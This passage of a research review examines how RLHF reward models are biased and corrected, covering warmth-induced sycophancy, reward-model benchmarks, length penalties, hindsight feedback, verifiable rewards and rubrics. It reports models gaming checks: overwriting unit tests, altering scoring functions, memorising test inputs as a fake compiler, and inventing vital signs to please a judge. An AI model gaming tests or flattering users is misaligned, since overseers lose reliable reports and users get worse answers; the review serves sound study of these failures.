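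Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for leaving the starting policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a lighter penalty. A short derivation shows why. Standardise ratings and quality so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under $\pi_0$, and let their correlation be $r$. The rating is then $rQ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is everything in the rating that doesn't correlate with quality. Training can't raise the average of $Z$ by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2\big]$. So

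$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{gain in rating} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and training raises ratings by 0.9 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 1, quality rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the policy has to move until $\chi^2$ is 4 to get the same rise in ratings, the lower bound is negative, so quality is not guaranteed to improve.

This is why they recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence that RLHF normally uses. In four test settings, including RLHF, they report that chi-squared penalties often gave a higher true reward and depended less on getting the size of the penalty right.

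To use the guarantee, a developer has to determine $r$ by measuring true quality on a sample of the starting policy's responses. The correlation can be positive overall but negative on some prompts, such as those from users who are in the wrong. Because $r$ describes the policy before training, it may also not hold once strong optimisation leads to unfamiliar kinds of response, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking.

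#### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty is a weak safeguard when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the chance that a response's reward exceeds $x$ falls off only as $1/x^3$, and that the very high rewards are all mistakes. Among the starting policy's responses, one in $10^{18}$ has a reward above a million. A policy that gives such a response once in 10,000 times, and otherwise matches the starting policy, raises its average reward by at least 100. Because the change affects so few responses, the KL divergence is only about 0.003 and average quality hardly improves.

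Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy while being no more useful. The problem disappears if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. Raising the average of a standard normal reward by 100 would then take a KL divergence of at least 5,000, and part of the gain would be real quality. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the heavy-tailed result is more relevant to future rewards than to existing ones.

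### Does a warmer model become less accurate?

We can't tell from these theorems how pleasantness and quality are related in an actual language model. One way to find out is to make a model more pleasant and measure how its accuracy changes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports this experiment on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

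Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT responses from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, and instructed it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses. Human raters found the new versions warmer.

The researchers tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The originals were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on average, from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. (The abstract's headline figure of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages.)

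The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. About 7 of those 11 points would have been there without the suggestion, so the warm models' greater tendency to agree with a mistake accounts for only about 4.

#### The controls

Warmth training might simply have damaged the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

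- The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- They refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Their responses were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- Three models fine-tuned on the same conversations in a cold style stayed about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes became more accurate.

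Asking the models to be warm in a system prompt, with no training, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

The cold-style control is the most important of these, and Shi and colleagues dispute what it shows. A cold rewrite is also more direct and concise, which might improve accuracy and hide damage from fine-tuning. They added the missing control by fine-tuning on the original ChatGPT responses without changing their tone. Their version used 15,870 conversations and three models of about 8 billion parameters.

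The table averages their results on the three question sets that both studies scored for accuracy (general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine).

| Change in accuracy, in points | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Fine-tuning on these conversations clearly lowered accuracy regardless of tone, and warmth had little or no consistent further effect. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between casual conversations and factual tests caused the drop.

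That objection is strong for small models but weaker for the larger ones, which kept their accuracy after cold fine-tuning on about a tenth as much data. Neither study fine-tuned a large model on the unaltered responses, which would be the obvious way to settle it.

Some of Shi and colleagues' other results also fit badly with their title. When the researchers used training data that resembled the tests, the warm models kept nearly all their accuracy on factual questions. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm models became less honest in all three cases, by 9 to 23 points. Models trained to vary their tone with the task were more honest than the warm ones every time. The test has only 125 items, so the individual figures are rough, but the drop in all three cases is suggestive. The researchers also ran a single trial of reinforcement learning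 with a reward for empathy, which is closer to optimising for pleasantness, and that model too became worse at recalling facts and less honest.

#### Is the trade-off fixed?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models on responses rewritten to be more pleasant can lower quality, though they say other ways of raising pleasantness might not. They didn't train on human ratings, so their experiment doesn't show that RLHF makes models inaccurate.

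*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, suggests that current models can often avoid the trade-off. The researchers wrote one system prompt asking for warmth in proportion to the situation and firmness under pressure, and another asking for a neutral, factual manner. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic.

| Model | No special prompt | Proportionate warmth |
|---|---|---|
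| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

With the warm prompt, the models withheld validation that the user deserved in at most 2 of 110 cases. The factual prompt reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but the models then withheld deserved validation in 8% to 42% of cases. The warm prompt's rules closely match what the test measures, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Even so, a model can evidently become much less sycophantic without becoming cold.

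Whether pleasantness correlates positively or negatively with quality depends partly on which responses the model can write. Raters who like warmth will choose dishonest responses if every honest candidate is curt, but they can choose honest ones if some candidates are both kind and honest.

### Four kinds of task

The table applies the conditions to four common kinds of request. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and individual prompts will differ.

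| | Checkable facts | Expert advice | Personal advice | Creative work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do raters share a criterion? | Yes, correctness | Experts mostly do | Often not: some want support, others candour | No, tastes differ |
| Do they have a stable view? | Yes, once they know the answer | Experts often do | Many form one on the spot | Often, about what they enjoy |
| Does "which is better?" capture it? | Fairly well, though tone affects the answer | Partly | Poorly, since people judge the conversation and not its results | Well, if the rater is the intended reader |
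| Can they check what matters? | Yes, with time and sources | Only with expertise, and some effects come later | Rarely, since they hear one side and the results come later | Mostly, by reading it |
| How does pleasantness relate to quality? | Opposed mainly when the user is wrong | Opposed when caveats or bad news matter | Opposed when the user is at fault | Largely part of it |
| What does a higher rating indicate? | Quality, if the rater looked up the answer | Quality, if experts had enough time | Comfort more reliably than quality | Quality for that reader, less so for others |

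Many requests fall into more than one category, but a single rating covers the whole reply. When someone asks for help with a cover letter, for example, the company's name is a checkable fact, the letter's tone is partly a matter of taste, and whether to apply for the job at all is a matter of personal advice.

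## How can ratings be audited and corrected?

Developers can test human ratings before using them as a training signal. The simplest audit is to show raters some of the same pairs of responses again a few days later, with the positions swapped. If raters often change their choice, many of the ratings are noise. This test doesn't detect consistent bias, however, because a rater who always prefers the kinder reply will pass it.

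An audit needs to include pairs of responses for which the developer already knows which is better. These pairs are most useful when the worse response is more pleasant, such as a warm endorsement of a user's mistake paired with a plain correction. If the better response is also friendlier, a rater can choose correctly by picking the friendlier response without checking the content. With 100 such pairs, the share of correct choices has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so a developer needs several hundred to detect a small bias or compare two groups of raters.

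Pairs of responses that differ only in tone, length or agreement with the user can be used to measure how much that feature affects human ratings. Developers can also score the same pairs with a reward model.

### Reading a reward gap

Suppose a cover letter names the wrong company, and two replies point this out. The plain reply does only that, while the warm one first calls the letter confident and engaging. A reward model scores the plain reply 1.0 and the warm one 1.6, which means it predicts that raters will choose the warm one about 65% of the time.

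That gap may be harmless, since a kind correction can be better than a curt one. To find out whether 0.6 is a lot, the developer can delete the warning from both replies and score them again:

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the wrong company | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Misses it | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Warmth adds 0.6 to 0.8 points to a reply's score, and catching the mistake adds 0.3 to 0.5. A warm reply that misses the mistake therefore scores higher than a plain one that catches it. If a policy could write only those two replies and started out writing them equally often, training at $\beta = 5$ would lead it to miss the mistake 82% of the time. If it could also write a warm reply that catches the mistake, training would favour that reply, which scores highest.

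A single pair of responses proves little, because an accident of wording may explain the gap in their scores. A developer should average over many pairs and have people judge the same pairs. If people have no preference but the reward model consistently scores one kind of response higher, the model has amplified a pattern in its training data, as it did with jargon in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests. If people show the same bias, collecting more of their ratings won't remove it.

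### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers mostly compare reward models on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished messages that people had sent to chatbots. A typical item has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

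The items cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and obeying precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Items in a sixth group each have several right answers. For example, when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every rainbow colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green. Human taste plays little part in deciding which responses are right. A program checks whether responses obey the precise instructions, and two language models had to agree on whether responses were factually accurate.

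Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the paper, at 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. Precise instructions were the hardest group, and two-thirds of the listed models got fewer than half of them right.

RM-Bench, an older benchmark, measures the influence of style. It pairs a right response with a wrong one and varies how elaborate each is. In the easy condition the right response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard condition the wrong one does. According to Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a leading reward model of 2024 scored 89% in the easy condition and 42% in the hard one, which is worse than guessing. The best of their own models scored 98% and 94%. (The same model reached 86.5% on RewardBench 2.)

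#### Does a high score predict a good policy?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects responses in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results of the responses they picked.

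The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that suited the policy raised this average to roughly 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from about 50% to 68%. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped much less because they came from a different model family or post-training stage than the policy. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

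*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on that benchmark shared a base model or had very similar training data, so much of the apparent progress came from variations on one model.

Most of the tests used to validate RewardBench 2 have answers that a program can check, such as maths and code. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore good evidence about choosing correct answers but weak evidence about choosing good personal advice. None of RewardBench 2's six groups of items tests whether a reward model prefers flattery to candour, so a developer would still need matched pairs to test this.

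### Why accuracy is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. A policy learns from differences between the scores of the responses it generates. A reward model can rank every possible response correctly and still give nearly equal scores to the ones the policy is likely to generate, so the policy has very little to learn from.

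Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The training time needed for a given improvement has a proven lower bound that grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance doesn't slow best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the responses, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

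To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against six reward models and used another reward model's scores as the true reward. Five were ordinary reward models that correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.11 compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the true reward.

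After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and most strongly, at 0.94, with the average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative sign means little because these figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow.

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. A reward model whose scores depend strongly on tone will have high variance, and a policy will learn tone from it quickly.

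### Asking raters for more, and helping them check

Developers can also change how they collect ratings. HelpSteer2's raters gave each response separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict each score, and the developer then decides how much weight to give each one. For example, the developer could double the weight on correctness and ignore verbosity.

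Some evidence suggests that this reduces the influence of style. On RM-Bench, Nemotron-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2's separate scores, dropped 25 points from the easy condition to the hard one, while the leading 2024 model mentioned above dropped 47. But Internlm2-20b-reward, which gives one overall score, dropped only 17, so the separate scores may not be the reason for Nemotron's smaller drop.

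Separate questions take more of a rater's time and don't guarantee separate judgements. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked extra factual errors in responses they had already dismissed as irrelevant, and HelpSteer2's raters often disagreed widely about correctness. A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true will still have to guess when scoring correctness separately. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA went back to asking for an overall preference and used specialist raters.

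Giving raters the means to check seems to help a good deal. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and measured the effect on a reward model's average benchmark score, which started at 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | +0.4 |
| Also notes on what a good response to that prompt needs | +1.1 |
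| Also search engines, language models and a protocol for checking | +3.2 |

The protocol required annotators to search the web for factual claims and to have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them, so the 0.4-point gain from ordinary rating could be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is harder to dismiss. Most of the benefit came from the tools and guidance, which fits the idea that raters must be able to check what makes one response better.

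### Cleaning the data with people and language models

Human annotators can't check tens of millions of pairs this carefully, so Liu and colleagues used the annotators' labels to guide language models. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and worked in two stages.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, people labelled a small set and language models labelled a larger one. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. They then searched the pool for pairs like the ones the reward model got wrong, up to eight for each mistake, and gave these to the language models with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

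The second stage used no new human labels. Broadly, it kept pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's prediction and sent the rest back to the language models. In the end, 26 million pairs remained.

In a single-round test, human filtering raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. With filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Training on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed improved the scores further, which suggests that many of the original labels were the wrong way round.

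The second stage keeps a pair when the original label and the reward model agree, so it doesn't remove a bias they share, and these benchmarks may not reveal that bias. The strong result on RM-Bench suggests that a preference for elaborate formatting didn't persist, but RM-Bench doesn't test for a preference for flattery.

### Subtracting the effect of length

If a reward model overvalues length, a developer can estimate the effect and take it out of the reward:

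$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ is the length of the response and $g$ is how much the reward rises with length in a set of test responses. LMArena's style control applies a similar idea to rankings. The correction takes almost no compute, but it is bound to look successful on the responses used to estimate $g$.

Adding such features to a reward model's inputs does not by itself remove their effect. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models extra inputs for length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. The models predicted the choices in HH-RLHF better, with the area under the ROC curve rising from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But if raters overvalue length, a model that predicts their choices better will reproduce that bias.

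Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts that curve from the reward. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations were calculated across all prompts, whereas best-of-N and RLHF compare responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter responses, and for three of them the link with length became stronger. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer responses, and one corrected model chose right answers 3.6 points less often than before.

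### When one bias replaces another

A correction can also remove the flaw it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens, testing three penalty sizes with four runs each.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
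|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the correction a success. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's levels.

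The researchers use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a penalty blocks one way of getting a higher score and training finds another. Hedging takes up words and reward models tend to score confidence highly, so a policy can shorten its responses by dropping caveats. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence. It explains the 15-point fall in accuracy less well, because a small model may also answer worse when it has fewer words to work out the answer. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the numbers may differ a lot in other setups.

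A length penalty could plausibly encourage flattery too, because defending a criticism takes space. In 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, how often the model gave in to the user didn't change significantly.

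#### What an audit on fixed responses can't detect

RewardBench 2 and similar benchmarks score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the bias or went too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the set. Their proof keeps the test set, reward model and correction the same and varies only the starting policy. The test results are identical, but the trained policies improve in some cases and get worse in others.

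A developer can tell these cases apart by doing best-of-N sampling or a short training run with and without the correction, then comparing the responses. The researchers recommend using at least two starting policies from different families and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. The results cover only the features the developer measured.

None of the 30 published corrections in one survey reported enough to establish that the bias was gone and had not shifted to another unwanted feature, though twelve did show that the policy improved overall. This standard is strict, since any change in another unwanted feature counts against a correction. Many developers would reasonably accept a slightly more confident model if its answers were much better.

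### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived a correction for sycophancy. For a prompt in which the user states a false belief, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting policy's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ the average among its corrections. RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. The proposed reward cancels this:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda^*(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

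$A$ is 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split among raters, the penalty is 0.41, and a policy that agreed 30% of the time before training still does so afterwards. Without the penalty, it would agree 76% of the time. If the reward is already higher for correcting the belief, the penalty is zero.

When agreeing responses differ in reward, the penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier example where one in ten agreeing responses was crude flattery that nearly always lost, the penalty is 0.30 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.38 at $\beta = 5$.

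This penalty is the smallest change that stops the amplification, because no other policy with the same or a lower rate of agreement has a smaller KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every agreeing response scales all their probabilities by one factor, so the relative probabilities among agreeing responses stay as RLHF set them, as do those among corrections. The penalty changes only the split between agreement and correction, and it lowers agreement no further than its rate before RLHF. It therefore preserves any sycophancy the model already had, which Yang and colleagues found accounted for most of the sycophancy in the small models they tested.

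Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single $\lambda$ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average agreement rate constant, though the rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Either version of the penalty needs a reliable way to detect that the user is wrong and that the response agrees. If the detector mistakes a true belief for a false one, the penalty discourages agreeing with users who are right. If it misses subtle endorsement, training will favour responses that praise the user's reasoning without stating the conclusion. Current detectors may not be good enough, since the language models that graded agreement for Bhattacharjee and colleagues often graded the same pair differently.

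Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. It is unknown whether the penalty would stop the drift in a full training run while keeping the other benefits of RLHF.

### Combining several reward models

A developer who doesn't know which bias to expect can train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Suppose three models give a strange response scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.2. Using the lowest score removes most of the response's advantage, but the developer has to run three models instead of one. Razin and colleagues suggest that using a group of reward models also helps because the group is less likely to give all of a policy's responses nearly equal scores.

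Taking the average or minimum score from an ensemble of reward models works when the models make different mistakes. If three models all learned from raters who like flattery, they might score a flattering response 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6, and neither the average nor the minimum would reveal a problem. Oprea and Bâra conclude from their review of the literature that ensembles make reward models more robust but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

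### Choosing which responses to check

Expert judgement can expose errors that reward models share, but experts can label only a few responses. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study which responses experts should label. In their method, a developer collects expert labels on a small sample of responses, uses them to correct a cheap reward such as a language-model judge, and then trains the policy on the corrected reward.

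An audit of ordinary responses from the current model will seldom include the rare, overrated responses that training can make common.

The researchers bound how far the trained policy $\pi_r$ can fall short of $\pi_h$, the policy that training on the true reward $h$ would give:

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C(\rho)\; \mathrm{Var}_\rho(h - r)$$

$J$ is the average true reward minus the usual KL penalty, $r$ is the corrected reward, and $\rho$ is the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. $C(\rho)$ is large if training on some plausible reward could produce a policy that often gives a response $\rho$ rarely includes. $C$ is smallest when $\rho$ is the "envelope", which selects each response in proportion to the highest probability that any policy trained on a plausible reward would give it. In practice, a developer can train a policy on the uncorrected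 judge, draw responses from it, and keep the less likely ones more often. The guarantee assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which the researchers admit a developer usually can't verify.

#### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and a judge scored how complete they were. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, so the model could raise its score by inventing a pulse or a blood pressure. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for the expert physicians. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, drawn either from the model's ordinary output or from the envelope, and then trained the model with the revised judge.

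| | Before training | Eight ordinary notes | Eight envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

The difference in quality between the two corrected judges was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). Training with the envelope notes barely changed quality, so nearly all of this difference came from avoiding a loss of quality.

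In the second experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer to each trivia question, and the researchers had told the judge to reward agreement. The model could give only the right answer or the user's. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary responses, but was 2.1% after the same number on envelope responses. Ordinary sampling needed more than 14,000 draws to reach every answer, compared with about 450 for the envelope.

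That comparison overstates the method's value, because there were only 116 possible answers and a developer could have listed and labelled them all. Real responses can't all be listed, so the clinical experiment is the more relevant test, though it used no physicians. Dandapanthula and colleagues also assume that the expert labels are correct. If the experts like flattery too, envelope sampling will select more flattering responses for them to approve.

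## What can replace ratings given on the spot, and what does each replacement get wrong?

A rater who lacks the facts has to guess, however carefully developers correct the ratings. Developers can give the rater more information, or they can base the reward on something other than a person's immediate reaction. The main options are feedback after the outcome, verifiable rewards, rubrics, AI feedback under written principles, and AI help for human raters. Each fixes a particular weakness of ordinary ratings but introduces a new proxy that the model can learn to exploit.

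### Rating advice once the outcome is known

An applicant who rates a chatbot's reply about a cover letter does so before any employer has read the letter. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose delaying the rating until the rater has seen what followed, or a simulation of it. RLHS stands for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", and it has four steps:

1. A real or simulated user asks a chatbot for advice and makes a decision.
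2. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what follows from the decision.
3. A rater compares two such conversations, knowing how each one turned out.
4. Developers train the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

In RLHS, the world model isn't given the chatbot's statements, so the chatbot can affect the outcome only by changing the user's decision. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, someone rating on the spot may believe it and give a high rating, whereas an RLHS rater learns that the claim is false before rating.

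Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be accurate, because errors that don't depend on the chatbot's replies give it no incentive to mislead. That is right about the chatbot's claims, but less so about its recommendations. If the simulation overrated expensive products, training would still reward the chatbot for steering people towards them.

Their main test was a shop with three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer could not. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the rater and the world model during training.

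The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
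| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who had only those would have had no reason to choose the better model.

The result is large, but the task suits the method unusually well. The researchers gave each shopper one definite requirement, and a table of facts showed whether a product met it. Participants chose among prepared questions in only ten scenarios and didn't spend their own money. People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they couldn't mark a chatbot down in their second rating for talking them out of a suitable product.

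There is no such table for advice about a quarrel. To simulate whether an apology would help, the world model has to predict how an absent person would react. If it is biased towards happy endings, advice will be rewarded for producing them in the simulation. Liang and colleagues accept that more complex situations will need simulations that adapt to the context.

Waiting for real outcomes avoids the guesswork, but it takes time, and the outcomes depend partly on luck. An employer may reject an applicant with a flawless letter because someone else was better qualified.

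Training on the shopping task alone also raised the chatbot's average hallucination score on a separate benchmark from 0.44 to 0.50 (higher is better), compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy score improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

### Checking answers with a program

Verifiable rewards replace the rater with a program. The developer collects problems with known answers or automatic tests. The policy writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the passing answers more likely.

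Many teams do this with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the other answers to the same problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

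Since 2024, developers have relied on verifiable rewards to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. DeepSeek described one such model, R1, in *Nature* in 2025. A program checks the answer, so a warm or confident tone doesn't affect the reward. At least where the check is sound, this avoids the problem Wen and colleagues found with raters, who missed errors.

Verifiable rewards also give no credit for a kind or clear explanation, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they cover only a limited subset of realistic language tasks. A program could check that a cover letter names the right company, but not whether it is persuasive.

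#### Passing the test without doing the task

A policy can also satisfy the program without doing what the developer wanted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites reports from 2025 of models that overwrote unit tests, altered the scoring function, or ended a program early so that it appeared to pass. In its own experiments on reasoning tasks, models left the checker alone but exploited its definition of a correct answer. For example, a checker that tests whether a rule sorts ten examples correctly will also accept a list of those examples in place of a rule.

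*SpecBench* (2026) measures the extent of this in large programming tasks. Coding agents receive a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combine those features, as a real user would. An agent that built what the specification describes should pass both sets.

Every frontier agent passed essentially all the visible tests, so the agents would have looked equally good on those tests alone. Gaps remained on the hidden tests, and smaller models had larger gaps. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

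A correct final answer can come from a poor method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that verifiable rewards encourage models to guess an answer and then check it, because a lucky guess gets full reward and giving up gets none. The researchers call this a conjecture and haven't tested it with a training experiment. The problem matters little to someone who needs only the answer, but it could matter a lot to a scientist who relies on the derivation. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a reward based only on final answers also lets models make up their reasoning.

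### Grading against a rubric

A verifiable reward amounts to a checklist with one item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extend the list so that it can cover open-ended questions:

1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria for a good response.
2. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the label sets the criterion's weight.
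3. The policy writes 16 responses to the prompt, and a judge model decides which criteria each response meets.
4. Training favours the responses that score highest.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight.

#### One rubric, two answers

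One of their medical rubrics covers how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

The table applies a shortened version of that rubric to two invented answers, using the weights from the researchers' experiments. One answer describes the patient's condition in detail, works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. The other says only, "Give about 150 mEq. Correct part of the deficit at first, because correcting it too fast is risky."

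| Criterion | Weight | Detailed answer, 780 mEq | Brief answer, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
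| Says that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Warns about correcting it too quickly | 0.9 | No | Yes |
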